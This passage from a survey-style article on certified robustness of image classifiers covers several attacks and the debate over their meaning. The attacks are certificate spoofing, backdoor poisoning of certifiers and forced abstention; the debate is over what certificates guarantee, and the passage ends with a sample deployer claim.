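| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the false answers had larger radii than the true ones, so a user who put more trust in larger radii would have been misled. On ImageNet, the false answers did not have larger radii at the two higher noise levels, perhaps because the attack tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong classes.

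The attack also worked on CROWN-IBP networks. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the smaller networks certified the right class for an average of 28% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and a wrong class for 33% of attacked images. All these certificates are technically correct, including those for a wrong class.

The changes needed have since become smaller. GhostCert, an attack introduced by Vo, Haq and colleagues (2025) in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, alters only the regions of an image that most affect the decision, and follows the outlines of objects. For one ImageNet picture with a certified radius of 0.40, the earlier Shadow Attack got the wrong class certified with a radius of 1.14, using a change of ℓ2 length 13.28. GhostCert got a radius of 1.23 in the wrong class with a change of length 4.

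A change of length 4 is ten times the picture's certified radius, but spread evenly over an ImageNet picture, it alters each colour value by less than three brightness steps. Changes far outside the guarantee can therefore still be hard to see, which is a serious problem for certificates on large images. Participants in Vo and colleagues' user study usually found GhostCert's images more natural than the Shadow Attack's, but they didn't compare them with the originals, so the study doesn't establish how hard the changes are to see.

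GhostCert's highest success rates, close to 100%, also need caution, because success in the appendix means only that an image lost the certificate for its original class. That would include images on which the model abstains. In a stricter test, the attacker had to obtain a certificate for a class chosen in advance. GhostCert succeeded for more than 80% of images against an ensemble at σ = 0.25, but for only six of 20 at σ = 0.5.

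### Other changes and other inputs

Each kind of change needs its own certificate. A small rotation moves almost every pixel, so it falls outside any small ℓp ball. Li, Weber and colleagues (2021) built certificates for such transformations and achieved 30.4% certified accuracy on ImageNet against rotations of up to 30 degrees. For programs and messages, even a well-chosen distance between feature lists may not match the edits an attacker can make.

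Some attacks don't start from an existing input. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) describes using a generative model to create digits that certified MNIST classifiers got wrong. Human annotators judged whether the images showed the intended digits. One of the classifiers had certificates for 94.2% of test images at a radius of 0.1, but these covered only inputs within that radius of those images.

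Certified accuracy on a test set estimates certified accuracy on new inputs from the same source. With 10,000 randomly chosen test inputs, we can be 95% confident that the true figure is at most about 1.2 percentage points lower. If the inputs in use come from a different source, the estimate may be far off. A system can avoid relying on the estimate by certifying each input as it arrives, but it then needs a way to handle inputs that fail certification.

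### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can add training data can prepare such failures in advance. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, enlarged the MNIST training set by 1% with images that had random labels and a white patch of 4 × 4 pixels in one corner. After certified training at radius 0.02, the network still had certificates for 97.2% of ordinary test images, but for only 33.8% of the same images with the patch added. A victim who didn't know about the patch would notice nothing in testing.

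These shares include certificates for wrong answers. At a radius of 0.05, 93.6% of images with the patch still had certificates, but accuracy on such images averaged only 8.8% across the five networks trained this way at different radii. Most of the certificates at 0.05 must therefore have been for the wrong digit, so the poisoning, which was meant to remove certificates, created false confidence instead.

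### Forcing the system to abstain

*Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Leino et al., 2022) shows that, even without poisoning, an attacker who stays within the permitted radius can make a model reject inputs it would otherwise classify correctly. Suppose an input is 0.8 from the decision boundary and the system requires a certificate of radius 0.5. Moving the input 0.4 towards the boundary leaves its class unchanged, but the remaining distance of 0.4 is too short for a certificate, so the model rejects it.

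A change within the required radius cannot force a rejection if the certifier can prove the model robust at twice that radius around the original input. For the LipNeXt network with 256 million parameters, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 14.4 percentage points lower at 72/255 than at 36/255, so an attacker with a budget of 36/255 might force rejections on up to 14.4% of images. Larger changes can do more damage. In one test, GhostCert used changes of length 2 to make a smoothed ImageNet classifier abstain on 84% of images.

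The harm depends on what happens next. Lorenz and colleagues write the average cost per input as

c_model + a × c_fallback,

where a is the share of inputs on which the model abstains. If the model takes 0.01 seconds and a human reviewer takes 10, raising a from 1% to 50% increases the average from 0.11 to 5.01 seconds. In their example of an app store, an attacker puts the trigger into a popular software library, and the resulting flood of manual reviews delays everyone's updates. A self-driving car that hands control to the driver whenever it can't certify a road sign could be disabled with stickers.

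Slow verifiers create a similar weakness. If the time limit is 1,000 seconds per input, 87 inputs that reach it would occupy a machine for a day.

### The surrounding system

A certificate covers only the model's calculation. It doesn't help if someone replaces the model file, swaps the image after the check or alters the answer on its way to the user. Conventional security certification has had the same problem. *SoK: Failure Modes in Common Criteria Product Evaluation* (2026) describes how someone defeated a certified PIN entry device by cutting a small hole in the case and using a paperclip to reach an internal line.

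### The case for certifying anyway

In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), Mangal, Leino and colleagues defend certification while accepting that real attackers need not stay within an ℓp bound. They call ℓp robustness a minimal requirement for security-critical uses, since a model that fails when pixels change invisibly is unlikely to withstand an attacker with more freedom. The methods also carry over to other changes. A rotation can be described by its angle, so a certificate can cover an interval of angles. But nobody can define exactly which images "look the same" to people. A second neural network could judge this, but an attacker might fool both networks at once.

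Their other main argument is that certification ends the cycle of researchers publishing defences that others then break, because a proof also covers future attacks. Two theorems make this precise. If different classes are at least 2ε apart and the true label never changes within ε of an input, certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack of size up to ε. And if a system answers only when it can certify the received input at radius ε, no attack of that size can make it give a different answer from the one the model gives on the original input.

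Certification ends the cycle of attacks and defenses within the perturbation set, apart from rounding errors and bugs. The cycle continues outside that set, as the progress from the Shadow Attack to GhostCert shows. The argument that robustness within an ℓp ball is a "minimal requirement" is convincing for images whose pixels an attacker controls, but weaker for malware, where the ball may contain only changes that are impossible in a working program.

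### Where the two sides disagree

If an attacker stays within ε, a certificate shows that no attack changed the answer, but not that there was no attack or that the answer is right. Both sides can accept this, although the two papers' theorems seem to contradict each other. Mangal and colleagues conclude in the formula for their second theorem that an input with a certificate "is not an adversarial example", but they state the condition that the attacker stays within ε only in the proof. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate reveals nothing about an attack.

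They do disagree about how people use certificates. Cullen and colleagues expect users to mistake certificates for general protection and neglect other precautions. This is plausible, and the missing condition in the formula shows how easily a guarantee can look broader than it is. But they present no survey or example of a deployer making this mistake, and Mangal and colleagues note that few practitioners use certified defences at all.

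It is unclear how much ℓp robustness helps against other kinds of change. Mangal and colleagues cite studies where it helped, but the spoofing attacks show that it can fail badly. Researchers could settle this for a particular application by running the same realistic attacks on certified and ordinary models.

The rest of the dispute is about the word "security". Mangal and colleagues count ruling out a precisely defined class of attacks as a security gain. Cullen and colleagues ask whether the whole system withstands a determined attacker who can choose any method. By that standard, certified robustness does not imply security, as their title says. Certificates still have some value, because an attacker who has to make a larger change has fewer options.

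### What a deployer could state

A deployer's claim should name the model, the permitted changes and the test data, and explain what happens when certification fails. For an invented classifier with a Lipschitz certificate, it could read:

> Version 3.1 sorts product photographs into ten categories. It answers automatically only if a check proves that its answer is the same for every image within an ℓ2 distance of 0.14, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1, and sends all other photographs to a person. On 10,000 randomly chosen customer photographs from June 2026 that we had not used in training, the model was right on 85%. It was right and passed the check on 73%, and was wrong and passed on 2%. If someone alters a photograph by no more than 0.14, the system will not give a wrong automatic answer unless the model was already wrong about the original. Such changes can make the system send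 more photographs to a person, but at least 59% of the test photographs would still get the right answer automatically. The check allows for rounding errors on our servers. We have proved nothing about larger changes, rotation, cropping or photographs from other sources, and the check does not protect against tampering with our training data or software. Passing the check does not prove that an answer is right or that a photograph is unaltered.
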